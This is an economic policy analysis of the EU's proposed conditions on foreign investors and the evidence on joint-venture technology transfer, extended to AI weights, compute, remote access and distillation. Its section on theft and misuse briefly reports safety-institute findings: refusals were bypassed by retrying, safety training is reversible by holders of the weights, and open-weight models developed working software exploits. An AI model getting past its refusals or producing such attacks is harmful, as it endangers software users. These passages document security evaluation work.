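On 4 March 2026 the European Commission proposed similar terms for some foreign investors in Europe, as part of its Industrial Accelerator Act. According to Widuto's summary for the European Parliament, *Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026), the terms would apply to investments of more than €100 million in batteries, electric vehicles, solar panels and critical raw materials, but only if the investor comes from a country with over 40 per cent of global manufacturing capacity in the industry concerned. The proposal names no country, but China is the obvious target. The South China Morning Post noted that many of the terms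 mirror those Beijing used for decades.

The Commission's text lists six conditions:

- The foreign investor holds no more than 49 per cent of the European company or factory.
- It invests through a joint venture in which European partners take an effective part in management and technology transfer.
- It licenses its patents and know-how to the European company, and the two share ownership of what they develop together.
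- It spends at least 1 per cent of the European business's yearly revenue on research in the EU, scaled to its share of control.
- EU workers make up at least half of the workforce at every level, including management, and receive training.
- It publishes a plan for using European suppliers and tries to buy at least 30 per cent of its inputs in the EU.

An investor must meet at least four of the six conditions, including the one on workers. The Commission's text is looser than the South China Morning Post's report that companies would have to form joint ventures and transfer technology to local partners. A Chinese battery maker that met the conditions on licensing, research, workers and suppliers could still own its European factory outright. It could grant the licence to its own European subsidiary, so independent European firms might not learn anything from it.

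The condition on workers is probably the best way to transfer tacit know-how, because it covers technical and managerial jobs and cannot be replaced by another condition. But it also has a gap, because the proposal counts as an EU worker any foreigner who already lives legally in the EU and has a work permit when hired.

National authorities would have to approve each investment in advance, and the Commission could take over cases worth more than €1 billion. Approved investors would have to report regularly on whether they still met the conditions. A company that failed to notify an investment would face a penalty payment of at least 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For a carmaker with annual sales of €50 billion, the minimum would be about €7 million, which would hardly deter the company unless the authorities imposed the penalty repeatedly.

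The economic case for the conditions is thin. According to Widuto, the Commission's internal review board first rejected the impact assessment, partly because it did not properly quantify the effects on foreign investment. The board passed a revised version with reservations. The assessment estimated that its preferred option would bring net benefits of about €8.7 billion in 2030, but that option made the conditions on investors voluntary. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the compulsory conditions in the proposal.

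BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, warned that unbalanced rules on foreign investment could create new problems. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents more than 1,000 Chinese-funded companies, objected to the investment conditions and legal uncertainty, according to Global Times' *EU's Industrial Accelerator Act risks 'counterproductive effects'* (2026). Trade unions supported the general direction but wanted binding rules on wages, working conditions and skills.

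The proposal is not yet law, and its terms may change. In July, EU governments still disagreed about the powers over foreign investment (Kroet, 2026, *EU Industrial Accelerator Act work going in 'right direction,' governments say*). In September, the members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal called for stricter limits on Chinese investment than the Commission had (Euronews, 2026, *European Parliament's report tightens investment conditions in the EU*).

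Verellen's *How European Is 'European'?* reports that by mid-November members had proposed more than 5,000 amendments, and the committees were due to vote on 1 December. Final negotiations between Parliament and governments had not begun. Ministers debated the Act again on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The EU institutions aim to reach a deal by the end of 2026, but under the Commission's text the conditions would not apply until a year after the law enters into force.

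Europe's bargaining power depends on how much Chinese companies gain by building there instead of exporting. A trade deal in October may have raised that gain by limiting hybrid exports. Brussels says China will more than halve its exports of hybrid vehicles to the EU under the deal, as The Irish Times reported in *EU and China strike deal to curb car exports and avert trade war* (2026).

But Beijing can restrict what technology its companies transfer abroad. In July 2025 it added methods for making certain battery cathode materials to its list of technologies that need an export licence. A Chinese company might therefore accept Europe's terms and then be unable to deliver the technology. American and European governments made little use of such controls when their carmakers and train builders taught Chinese partners.

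The Commission could later extend the conditions to other industries, such as other clean-energy technologies. Its proposal expressly rules out extending them to artificial intelligence, other digital technologies, quantum technologies and semiconductors. It also exempts investments aimed at providing services, so the conditions would not apply to a foreign company that built a data centre in Europe to sell cloud computing.

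## What local firms learned from joint ventures: the evidence

China capped foreign ownership on the theory that Chinese companies would learn from their foreign partners. Most studies find that they did. But in the car industry, where the evidence is most detailed, having a foreign partner explains only about a twelfth of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars. Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner also improved greatly.

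### What Chinese carmakers learned from their partners

China required foreign carmakers to have a local partner to build cars there, so researchers cannot compare these joint ventures with factories that foreigners owned outright. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two groups of Chinese carmakers. Affiliated companies, such as SAIC, co-owned a joint venture and also sold cars under their own brands. Unaffiliated companies, such as BYD and Geely, had no foreign partner.

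The researchers asked whether an affiliated company's own cars were good at the same things as its joint venture's cars. BMW's venture with Brilliance, for example, builds cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) builds fuel-efficient cars. If knowledge passes between partners, Brilliance's own cars should have relatively good engines and FAW's should be relatively fuel-efficient.

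The data came from surveys by J.D. Power, a market research company, between 2001 and 2014. Car owners reported faults in the first 90 days and rated how well they liked the car. Their answers covered 19 aspects of quality, from the transmission to the seats. In a manuscript of June 2024 with the same headline estimate, the researchers describe how they analysed these scores in two steps:

- For each model in each year, they removed the car's overall quality and the typical score for each aspect among cars of the same class. The remainder shows what the model is relatively good or bad at.
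- They paired every Chinese-brand model with every joint-venture model on sale in the same year. This gave 13,946 pairs, of which 723 linked a venture's car to its own Chinese partner's car. They then tested whether the linked pairs had more strengths in common.

Chinese carmakers did learn from their joint ventures. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese cars. The resemblance between two models from the same joint venture was about six times as strong. The partners had therefore picked up roughly a sixth of what made the foreign-designed cars distinctive.

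To estimate the effect on quality, Bai and colleagues applied the same fraction, 0.098, to the gap in faults. Affiliated companies' cars had 498 faults per 100 vehicles in 2001, while joint-venture cars averaged 179 over the whole period. The gain from affiliation is 0.098 × (498 − 179), or about 31 faults per 100 vehicles. This is 8.3 per cent of the 375-fault reduction that affiliated companies made between 2001 and 2014.

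The 8.3 per cent is the extra gain from having a partner. It leaves out anything that all Chinese carmakers learned from foreign companies and any savings in production costs. The researchers also assumed, without testing it separately, that general quality passes between partners at the same rate as particular strengths.

Foreign carmakers probably did not pick partners that already resembled them. Most of the affiliated companies hardly made passenger cars when the early ventures began, and politics and chance decided some of the matches. In 1978 a Chinese minister travelled to Germany to visit Daimler-Benz, noticed that most cars on the road were Volkswagens, and went to see Volkswagen too. Volkswagen's Shanghai venture followed six years later.

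Bai and colleagues also found that the pattern held even when the partners' factories were in different provinces, and that shared customers and brand image did not explain it. Patent sales cannot explain it either, since only 27 of 10,626 patent transfers and licences in the car industry came from a joint venture.

A more serious weakness is the small number of companies, since the survey covered only ten affiliated carmakers in 2014. When the researchers assigned partners to companies at random, 8 per cent of the resulting networks produced an effect at least as large as the actual network did. The effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

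### Learning without a required partner

Bai and colleagues studied how the knowledge spread, using the LinkedIn job histories of 52,898 people in the industry and data on who supplied parts for which car. They estimate that job changes account for 34 per cent of the extra learning by affiliated companies and shared suppliers for 14 per cent. A supplier that has learned to meet Volkswagen's standards can also sell better parts to a Chinese carmaker.

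These percentages are rough. LinkedIn covers only some workers, and companies that already cooperate closely may exchange more staff for other reasons. In a 2022 version of the paper, the estimated contributions were up to 54 per cent for job changes and up to 65 per cent for suppliers. The finding that both routes matter is more reliable than any particular split between them.

Neither route depends on local ownership, since engineers leave wholly foreign-owned factories too. Of the workers who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27 per cent went to the venture's own partner, about three times the share expected if they had moved at random. The other workers, nearly three-quarters, took their skills to other Chinese carmakers. Where more workers moved, unaffiliated companies' cars also came to share more strengths with the joint venture's cars.

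Unaffiliated carmakers cut their faults per 100 cars from 348 in 2001–2003 to 133 in 2014, while affiliated carmakers cut theirs from 485 to 123. So a Chinese carmaker could improve without owning half of a joint venture. It may still have needed joint ventures nearby, since it could hire their staff and use their suppliers.

Bai and colleagues expect that lifting the ownership cap will do little to slow Chinese carmakers, because most of the quality gap had closed by 2014 and workers will keep changing jobs. They did not examine what would have happened if China had never imposed the cap. Its absence might have mattered more in 1984, when hardly any Chinese company could build a modern car.

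Li and Lazonick name joint ventures, work in global supply chains and the return of experienced engineers from abroad as China's main ways of learning. A country can encourage the last two without setting conditions on foreign ownership.

### Partners and outsiders in other industries

*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018, since revised) covers joint ventures across Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007. The researchers linked official lists of ventures to company accounts and patent records. Foreign investors tended to choose partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative than other Chinese firms, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefits of a venture. The researchers therefore compared how each partner changed after its venture began with how firms that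 never had one changed.

A partner's productivity rose by about 7.3 per cent, and its patent applications by about 5 per cent. Before the ventures began, future partners had not been improving noticeably faster than other firms, which supports the view that the ventures caused the gains. The productivity estimate is imprecise, and the margin of error puts it between about 1 and 14 per cent. A different method, designed for ventures that start in different years and have unequal effects, estimated the productivity gain at 15 per cent.

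Other Chinese firms gained too. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, each additional percentage point in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales was associated with about 0.9 per cent higher productivity at other Chinese firms in that industry. From 2002 the figure was about 1.5 per cent. Firms that sold to industries with many joint ventures showed no gain before 2002 but a clear one afterwards.

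These larger gains came after China had dropped many of its joint-venture requirements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign companies shared more technology once they trusted China's rules and had better legal protection. That would weaken the case for forced transfer, but the timing alone can't prove their explanation, because China also cut tariffs and privatised state companies in those years.

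However, in an October 2019 version of the study, the same researchers found that joint ventures brought larger gains to other firms in their industry than wholly foreign-owned companies did. If that is right, local firms could learn less when a country lets foreign companies enter without a local partner. The comparison no longer appears in the abstract of the latest version, so it is a weak basis for a joint-venture rule.

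*The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller group more closely. It covered 176 Chinese firms that had each formed a first joint venture, and matched them to similar firms that never formed one. Four years later, the Chinese partners' sales were 27 per cent higher relative to the matched firms. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to learning, such as access to the foreign partner's customers, but two changes in patenting suggest that knowledge was spreading. The Chinese partners began to patent in the same technical fields as the foreign company, and other Chinese firms cited that company's patents more often.

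### When a partner has less reason to innovate

A joint venture can also make the local partner complacent. In *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption*, Howell (2018) studied how carmakers responded when China tightened its fuel-economy standards. A company could comply by improving its technology or by making its cars lighter and less powerful. Chinese carmakers tended to make less powerful, cheaper cars, and those with joint ventures did so more than independent ones. Howell concluded that the joint-venture policy had backfired.

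Her result fits the partners' finances, since a company that receives half the profits from a popular Volkswagen has less need to risk money on an engine of its own. SAIC launched its own Roewe brand only in 2006, 22 years after the Shanghai venture with Volkswagen began. But the affiliated carmakers were also state-owned, and state companies often had weak incentives even without a foreign partner, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the joint ventures.

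Howell's findings and those of Bai and colleagues can both be true. Bai and colleagues controlled for each car's overall quality before looking for shared strengths. If a partner learned about engines but put less effort into its cars generally, their method would detect the learning but miss the lost effort. The 8.3 per cent figure therefore does not account for any loss of incentive.

In Choi and colleagues' economic model, leading Chinese firms also do less of their own research when joint ventures bring them technology. In their data, however, partners filed more patents after forming a venture, as Jiang and colleagues also found. Patent counts are a poor measure of how useful inventions are, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the loss of incentive in the car industry was not universal.

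### Older technology for joint ventures

Foreign companies can also limit what a partner learns by choosing which technology to bring. Mansfield and Romeo (1980), in *Technology Transfer to Overseas Subsidiaries by U.S.-Based Firms*, asked American multinationals how old their technologies were when they sent them abroad. The average age was about six years for technology sent to subsidiaries in rich countries, about ten for subsidiaries in developing countries, and about thirteen for technology transferred through licences and joint ventures.

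That difference is consistent with companies keeping their newest methods away from potential rivals. But the evidence is old and does not separate licences from joint ventures. Companies may also have licensed technology because it was already ageing, in which case choosing a joint venture did not cause the delay.

Bai and colleagues describe the same pattern in China's first car ventures, where foreign companies shipped complete sets of parts for outdated models to be assembled in China. The kits were profitable because the import duty on a finished car was 180 to 220 per cent before 1994, and with few competitors, the companies faced little pressure to send anything better. Very little technology reached the Chinese side, so the government banned the assembly of such kits in its 1994 car policy.

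Giving the local partner a larger share can therefore be counterproductive. If the foreign company expects to lose its technology and keep less of the profit, it may bring older technology or stay away. Müller and Schnitzer analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Technology Transfer and Spillovers in International Joint Ventures* and found that a joint venture is sometimes against the host country's interest, even when knowledge would leak from it.

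### Gains and losses for whole countries

Company data can't show how a transfer policy affects an entire economy, so some economists use models. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, built theirs around "technology capital", the know-how, brands and organisation that a company can use in several countries at once. In the model, a foreign company gives China part of its technology capital in return for market access. Chinese productivity rises, but a company that expects to give its knowledge away has less reason to invest in new knowledge. They concluded that the policy had significantly affected innovation and welfare around the world.

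Choi and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened if, from 1999, the United States had banned its companies from forming joint ventures in China. American welfare would have been 1.2 per cent higher and Chinese welfare 10.3 per cent lower, measured as a permanent change in consumption. Large American companies would have lost 22 per cent of their profits, while smaller ones and workers would have gained.

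The American gain arises because each company, when deciding whether to share technology, considers its own profits but not the harm to other American companies that will later face a stronger Chinese competitor. This gives a supplier country's government a reason to restrict transfers that its own companies accept. But the result depends on how far ahead the supplier is. In the same model, a ban on new ventures from 2025 would make Americans worse off because Chinese firms have caught up so much.

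The 10.3 per cent estimate covers the loss of all local production by American companies, because in the model they can export to China or form a joint venture but cannot build their own factories there. It is therefore not the value of China's ownership rule, and a host country that simply dropped its joint-venture requirement would lose much less.

### Thailand's car-parts makers

Thailand has also built a large car industry around foreign companies, most of them Japanese. From the 1970s until 2000, it required assemblers to use a minimum share of local parts. The assemblers needed suppliers that could meet their standards, so they showed Thai firms how to control quality and organise production. Many Thai firms also formed joint ventures with Japanese parts makers or bought licences from them. After the 1997 financial crisis, many of the Thai owners sold control to their foreign partners.

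It would be wrong to credit the majority-ownership rule with this learning. The rule has generally not applied to parts makers since 1999. In earlier decades, ownership limits applied alongside local-parts rules, high tariffs and conditions attached to investment promotion, so measuring the effect of the limits would require separating it from the effects of these other policies.

In *Foreign Direct Investment and Technology Spillover*, Kohpaiboon (2006) compared Thai manufacturing industries and found that local firms gained more from foreign investment in industries open to trade. In protected industries the gains were smaller or even negative. His comparison isolates the effect of trade protection, not that of the ownership rule. The OECD also found no study of how protected service firms had used their protection, so there is little evidence that Thai companies learned anything because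 of the 51 per cent rule.

### Why the estimates differ

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so they cannot be used to conclude that joint ventures worked better in one industry than in another. The 27 per cent is growth in sales, which includes the effect of new machines and new customers. The 7.3 per cent is growth in productivity, meaning how much a firm produces with the same workers and equipment. The 8.3 per cent is a share of an improvement that had many causes.

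The unaffiliated carmakers were also learning from foreigners, because they hired people from joint ventures and shared suppliers with them. Comparing affiliated companies with unaffiliated ones therefore leaves out whatever both groups learned. Similarly, if firms without a partner benefit from ventures in their industry, the estimates of partners' gains in the studies of manufacturing as a whole may be too low.

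The car industry was unusual as well. It had a few large state-owned partners that earned good profits behind high tariffs, and foreign companies could enter only through a joint venture. The ventures that Jiang and colleagues studied also included textile, electronics and chemical firms. By 2002, 60 per cent of the foreign investment entering China went to wholly foreign-owned companies, so many foreign companies that took a partner then probably chose to. A company that wants its venture to succeed has more reason to teach its partner than one that was forced into the venture. The gains in manufacturing as a whole are therefore a poor guide to what a compulsory joint venture would achieve.

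### Where learning was strongest

Partners learned most under the following conditions, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

- **The partnership lasted long enough.** Bai and colleagues found clear learning only between carmakers that had been partners for more than ten years. Ventures formed after 2000 showed none by 2014.
- **The partner did similar work of its own.** Nearly all the shared strengths were between cars of the same class. A company that helped build large saloons did not become noticeably better at small ones.
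- **The venture produced a lot.** Learning increased with the number of cars the joint venture had made but not with the number the Chinese partner had made on its own. This suggests that the partner learned by watching an experienced producer at work.
- **People could change jobs, and suppliers could serve both sides.** Together these two routes account for nearly half of the extra learning in the car industry, by the latest estimate.
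- **The partner was young and privately owned.** Jiang and colleagues estimate productivity gains of about 14 per cent for younger partners and almost none for older ones. Gains also shrank as the state's share in the partner rose, and on their figures would disappear at a share of about 40 per cent. State-owned carmakers did adopt some of their partners' strengths, so state ownership did not rule out all learning.
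- **The foreign company had a reason to bring good technology.** China's early car ventures lacked one, because outdated kits sold well without competition.

A foreign partner from a technologically leading country may also help, but the evidence is weak. Jiang and colleagues found larger productivity gains with American and British partners, and more patenting with German ones. However, they tested 27 places of origin for both outcomes and reported the four results that were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 54 tests at their 10 per cent threshold.

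A long joint venture with a partner willing to teach may not be enough for a firm to adopt that partner's methods. General Motors and Toyota ran a car factory together in California from 1984 to 2010, which gave General Motors ample opportunity to study Toyota's production methods. Bai and colleagues recount that General Motors largely failed to spread those methods to its other American factories.

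## How AI models and compute differ from factories

When a foreign carmaker builds a factory, it needs local workers, who learn how to make cars on the job. Chinese carmakers picked up some of their partners' strengths this way. But people can use AI without learning how to make it. A hospital could run a model for years without anyone there learning how to train one. So a host country that asks an AI company for "technology" has to decide which of several very different assets it wants.

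### Five assets compared

The table sets a car plant beside four things that a host might ask for.

| Asset | Cost of a second copy | Can the foreign owner take it back? | How fast it ages | What else users need | What locals learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car plant | Often more than $1 billion | It can close the plant, but the building and trained workers stay | Over many years | Parts suppliers, skilled workers, buyers | Production, quality control, some design |
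| AI data centre | Up to billions of dollars | It can switch off machines it runs, but chips it has sold are hard to recover | Chips within several years, the building much more slowly | Power, cooling, networks, models to run | Building and operating large computer systems |
| Weights file | Almost nothing | No | Within months | Chips, software, engineers | Running and adapting the model |
| Remote access | Nothing to copy, since users pay for each use | Yes, at once | The developer keeps it current | An internet connection and the developer's permission | Using the model and building products on it |
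| Ability to train a frontier model | Years of practice and a very large budget | No, but staff can leave and chip supplies can stop | Methods quickly, experience more slowly | Compute, data, money | How to build the next model |

How fast a technology ages affects what a host can gain from an old version of it. Volkswagen's Shanghai venture kept selling a 1981 car until 2012, but AI models lose their value much sooner. According to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It published those of a stronger successor 100 days later. A company that had paid for a model like Kimi K3 in July would have been competing with a better free one by November.

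A data centre is more like a factory than an AI model is, because it is expensive and hard to move. But people don't learn how to make chips by running a data centre. Dennis and colleagues think that chip manufacturing may be viable only in regions that already do some advanced manufacturing. They consider packaging chips and building and managing data centres more realistic opportunities for developing countries.

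The ability to train a frontier model is the hardest of the five to acquire. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the estimates exclude salaries.

### Copying a trillion-parameter model

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, would fit in a file of about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit internet link carries 10 billion bits a second, so it could transfer the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At half that speed, the transfer would take less than half an hour.

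Real models are close to this example. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and TrustList's *Ergo* gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters. Users can choose among files of 626 gigabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 2.22 terabytes, which store each parameter in roughly 4, 8 or 16 bits. The smallest would take about eight minutes to send over the same link.

Running the model takes expensive hardware as well as a copy of the file. To answer questions quickly, the chips need to hold all the weights in their fast memory. An Nvidia B200 chip has 192 gigabytes, according to a user's hardware estimate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the example model's 1,000 gigabytes of weights need at least six chips. At the World Bank's price of $30,000 to $40,000 each, six chips would cost $180,000 to $240,000. They would have only 152 gigabytes left for the text that all the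 users are working on.

Serving many people takes far more chips than that minimum. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, but it stores most of them in so few bits that the download is only 1.56 terabytes, which nine B200 chips could hold. Yotta Labs, which rents out chips and so has an interest in the question, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for regular service. Sixty-four Nvidia Blackwell chips would cost about $2 million to $2.6 million, before spending on buildings, networks and power. A ministry could therefore have the file and still be unable to offer the model to the whole country.

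The host could rent the chips instead. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on rented cloud servers. But the host would then depend on the cloud company rather than the developer, and the cloud company can also end the contract.

Copying is so easy that a developer required to hand over a model's weights could do so in an afternoon. The host country could check the delivery by putting the same questions to the delivered model and to the developer's online service. If the delivered model did much worse, the developer probably supplied an older or weaker version. This is easier than checking whether a carmaker has taught its local engineers everything it promised, but it tests only how well the model performs, not whether anyone has learned how the developer made it.

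### Permanent copies and revocable access

A developer that hands over weights cannot get them back, since it cannot find and delete every copy. This protects the host. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can rely on a model that the provider cannot change or discontinue. That matters to a hospital that has spent a year testing a diagnostic tool, because a model accessed remotely may behave differently after an update.

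Remote access can also end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Governments had worried about this long before. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes a report by Australia's national science agency warning that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". Japan gave independence from foreign technology as one aim of its Fugaku language model.

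Rented compute is equally easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues count this as an advantage of sharing compute through the cloud, because a provider can adjust or end access as needs change. For a host country, it is a risk that only a contract with notice periods and penalties would limit, and the provider's government could still order the provider to break that contract.

### The open-weight test

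A transferred model has to be better in some useful way than free open-weight models. To judge this, the host country needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models, according to the latest estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI performance and found the first publicly available closed model to have reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

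The baseline is lower for a host that won't use Chinese models. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real lag behind the laboratories could be longer.

Other measures mostly give a larger gap. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the lag averaged four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. For cyber skills, AISI's tests put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated six to seven.

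*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how well the model will handle unfamiliar work.

Amazon (2026) reported an even sharper contrast when it released its Ergo model. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. Ergo scored 20.5, the best result for an open-weight model. Amazon wrote the test and may have chosen tasks that suit its own model, but that would not explain why other companies' latest closed models scored at least twice as high as Ergo.

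So a host that wants AI for simple office work may already have what it needs. One that wants AI to run long engineering projects could gain a lot from a closed model, but not for long. If the lag stays constant, a delivered model stays ahead of free models for roughly the lag minus the model's age on delivery. Suppose a model reaches the host 60 days after its release, the time Thai law allows officials to decide on a single licence. The host would then be ahead for about a month if the lag is 93 days, or for six to eight months if it is the eight to ten months found on private benchmarks.

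A host could also ask for every new version. That would keep the model current but make the host depend again on the developer's cooperation, though it would keep the versions it already had.

Companies often transfer old technology, which makes the test harder to pass. In Mansfield and Romeo's survey, technology transferred through licences and joint ventures was about thirteen years old on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. A transferred model just over a year old may therefore be no better than one that people can run at home.

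Some countries have already used free model weights as a starting point. According to Chavez, Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages including Thai, from scratch. It built the second on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, and that version generally beat other open models in those languages. Taiwan adapted Llama models for its own system on a budget of $7.4 million. Neither needed to make technology transfer a condition of Meta's entry to its market.

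A transfer can still pass the test without a higher overall score if, for example, the developer supplies a model that is much better in Thai or sends engineers to help install it. Licence terms matter too, because weights that are free to download may still carry restrictions. Ergo, for instance, comes under Amazon's own licence rather than a standard open-source one.

### Know-how that the file leaves out

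None of the sixteen notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for the training data, so engineers who receive the weights can't repeat the training. A Swiss public consortium has released its model's data and training code along with the weights. A host that wants its engineers to learn how to train models may get more from that release than from a stronger model whose developer doesn't explain how it was trained.

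Even a full training recipe leaves out tacit know-how. Suppose a training run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong in its third week. The team can wait, go back to an earlier saved version or change the data, and a bad choice may waste millions of dollars. Someone who has seen similar failures will choose better. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), experts' time limits how fast such knowledge spreads, and contracts to transfer it are always incomplete. A government can require a developer to take fifty trainees, but it can't list in advance what they should learn from a failed run.

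The careers of AI researchers suggest that this know-how moves with people. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the people and organisations behind large language models and describes their network as small and dense. It traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which itself recruited heavily from the research group Google Brain. The map doesn't prove that know-how made the later companies successful, because well-known researchers also raised far more money from investors than newcomers could.

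Research on other technologies supports the same explanation. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews studies of "learning by hiring", in which companies gained technical know-how by hiring engineers from more knowledgeable companies. Workers who changed jobs spread skills through China's car industry in a similar way.

In AI, however, trained staff may take their skills abroad. Dennis and colleagues report that top researchers at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, and that in 2022 only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If an American developer trains a Thai engineer in Bangkok, the engineer's next job could well be in California. A training condition is therefore unlikely to build local skills unless trained staff also have good jobs to move to at home.

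How much local staff learn also depends on the kind of work they do. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that AI specialists need to learn how models behave in real use, which is hard in rigid organisations that separate AI development from daily operations. Specialists who have worked only in such places may struggle to apply their skills elsewhere. If so, a host country would learn little from a sales office, and perhaps not much from a laboratory where local staff only label data. It would do better to ask for jobs in which local engineers run experiments and fix models that customers are using.

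AI may weaken the argument that passing on know-how requires close personal contact. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) argues that language models absorb human habits of reasoning and problem-solving, and can then share at least part of this know-how with everyone. An engineer in Bangkok can already ask a model why a training run is failing. That probably helps most with widely practised skills, such as adapting an existing model or managing a group of servers. A model is less likely to provide the unpublished lessons of a rival laboratory, and its developer has strong reasons to keep its own lessons out of the answers. The paper's argument is one physicist's view of where science is heading, and it isn't based on a comparison of people trained with and without such help.

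AI could also make a training condition harder to fulfil. Junior researchers learn partly by doing routine work under supervision. If a developer gives that work to AI systems, it will have fewer useful tasks for trainees, and the host country may get classroom courses instead of on-the-job training.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains its own "student" model to answer in the same way. The developer needs only remote access to the teacher, not its weights. Google has long complained about the practice, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts.

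AI models process text in tokens, each roughly a word. If each answer in such a campaign contained 1,000 tokens, 100,000 answers would supply 100 million. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models on 980 billion tokens, nearly 10,000 times as many. A campaign of that size could therefore improve a working model, but it would supply far too little text to train one from scratch.

It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped open-weight developers catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in CAISI's tests, the model that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) published in June 2026 matched an OpenAI model released only six months earlier. Something other than compute must have kept the gap small. Distillation may be the reason, but skilled staff and published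 research could also explain it.

Distilled models may also have weak spots. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if the teacher model's safeguards blocked the most dangerous answers, leaving the student model few examples to learn from, but nobody has shown that this happened.

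A host could also ask for permission to use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a developer's model. AI companies usually forbid customers to train competing models this way, but the host could ask for an exception for a limited purpose, such as a small medical model in Thai. The developer would keep its weights and could cut off access if the host went beyond the agreed purpose. Local engineers would probably learn more than if they had received a finished file, because they would do the training themselves.

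### Theft and misuse

Each additional holder of a private weights file gives thieves another place to steal it from. If each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance of having the file stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among ten holders is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and a real thief would look for the holder with the weakest security. A single theft is enough for the file to spread, because the thief can copy it as easily as anyone else.

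Whoever holds a model's weights can also misuse the model, or let others do so. AISI points out that a developer can detect misuse, ban users and fix newly discovered weaknesses only while it controls access. A developer that has handed over the weights can send a corrected version but can't make the holder install it.

AISI adds that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In its tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, AISI got past the occasional refusals by trying again. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software.

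Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a newer Z.ai model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

Giving another holder a model that is already public adds almost no risk, since anyone can download it. The risk comes from sharing private weights that are more capable than the public ones. Only these weights pass the open-weight test on capability, so a developer has the strongest security reasons to refuse the transfers that a host would most want.

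### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access reply that it is also dangerous for a few companies to control AI, and that many communities will never get suitable tools by renting them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet signal. Krikorian writes that the whole idea of such projects is for the communities to own the technology.

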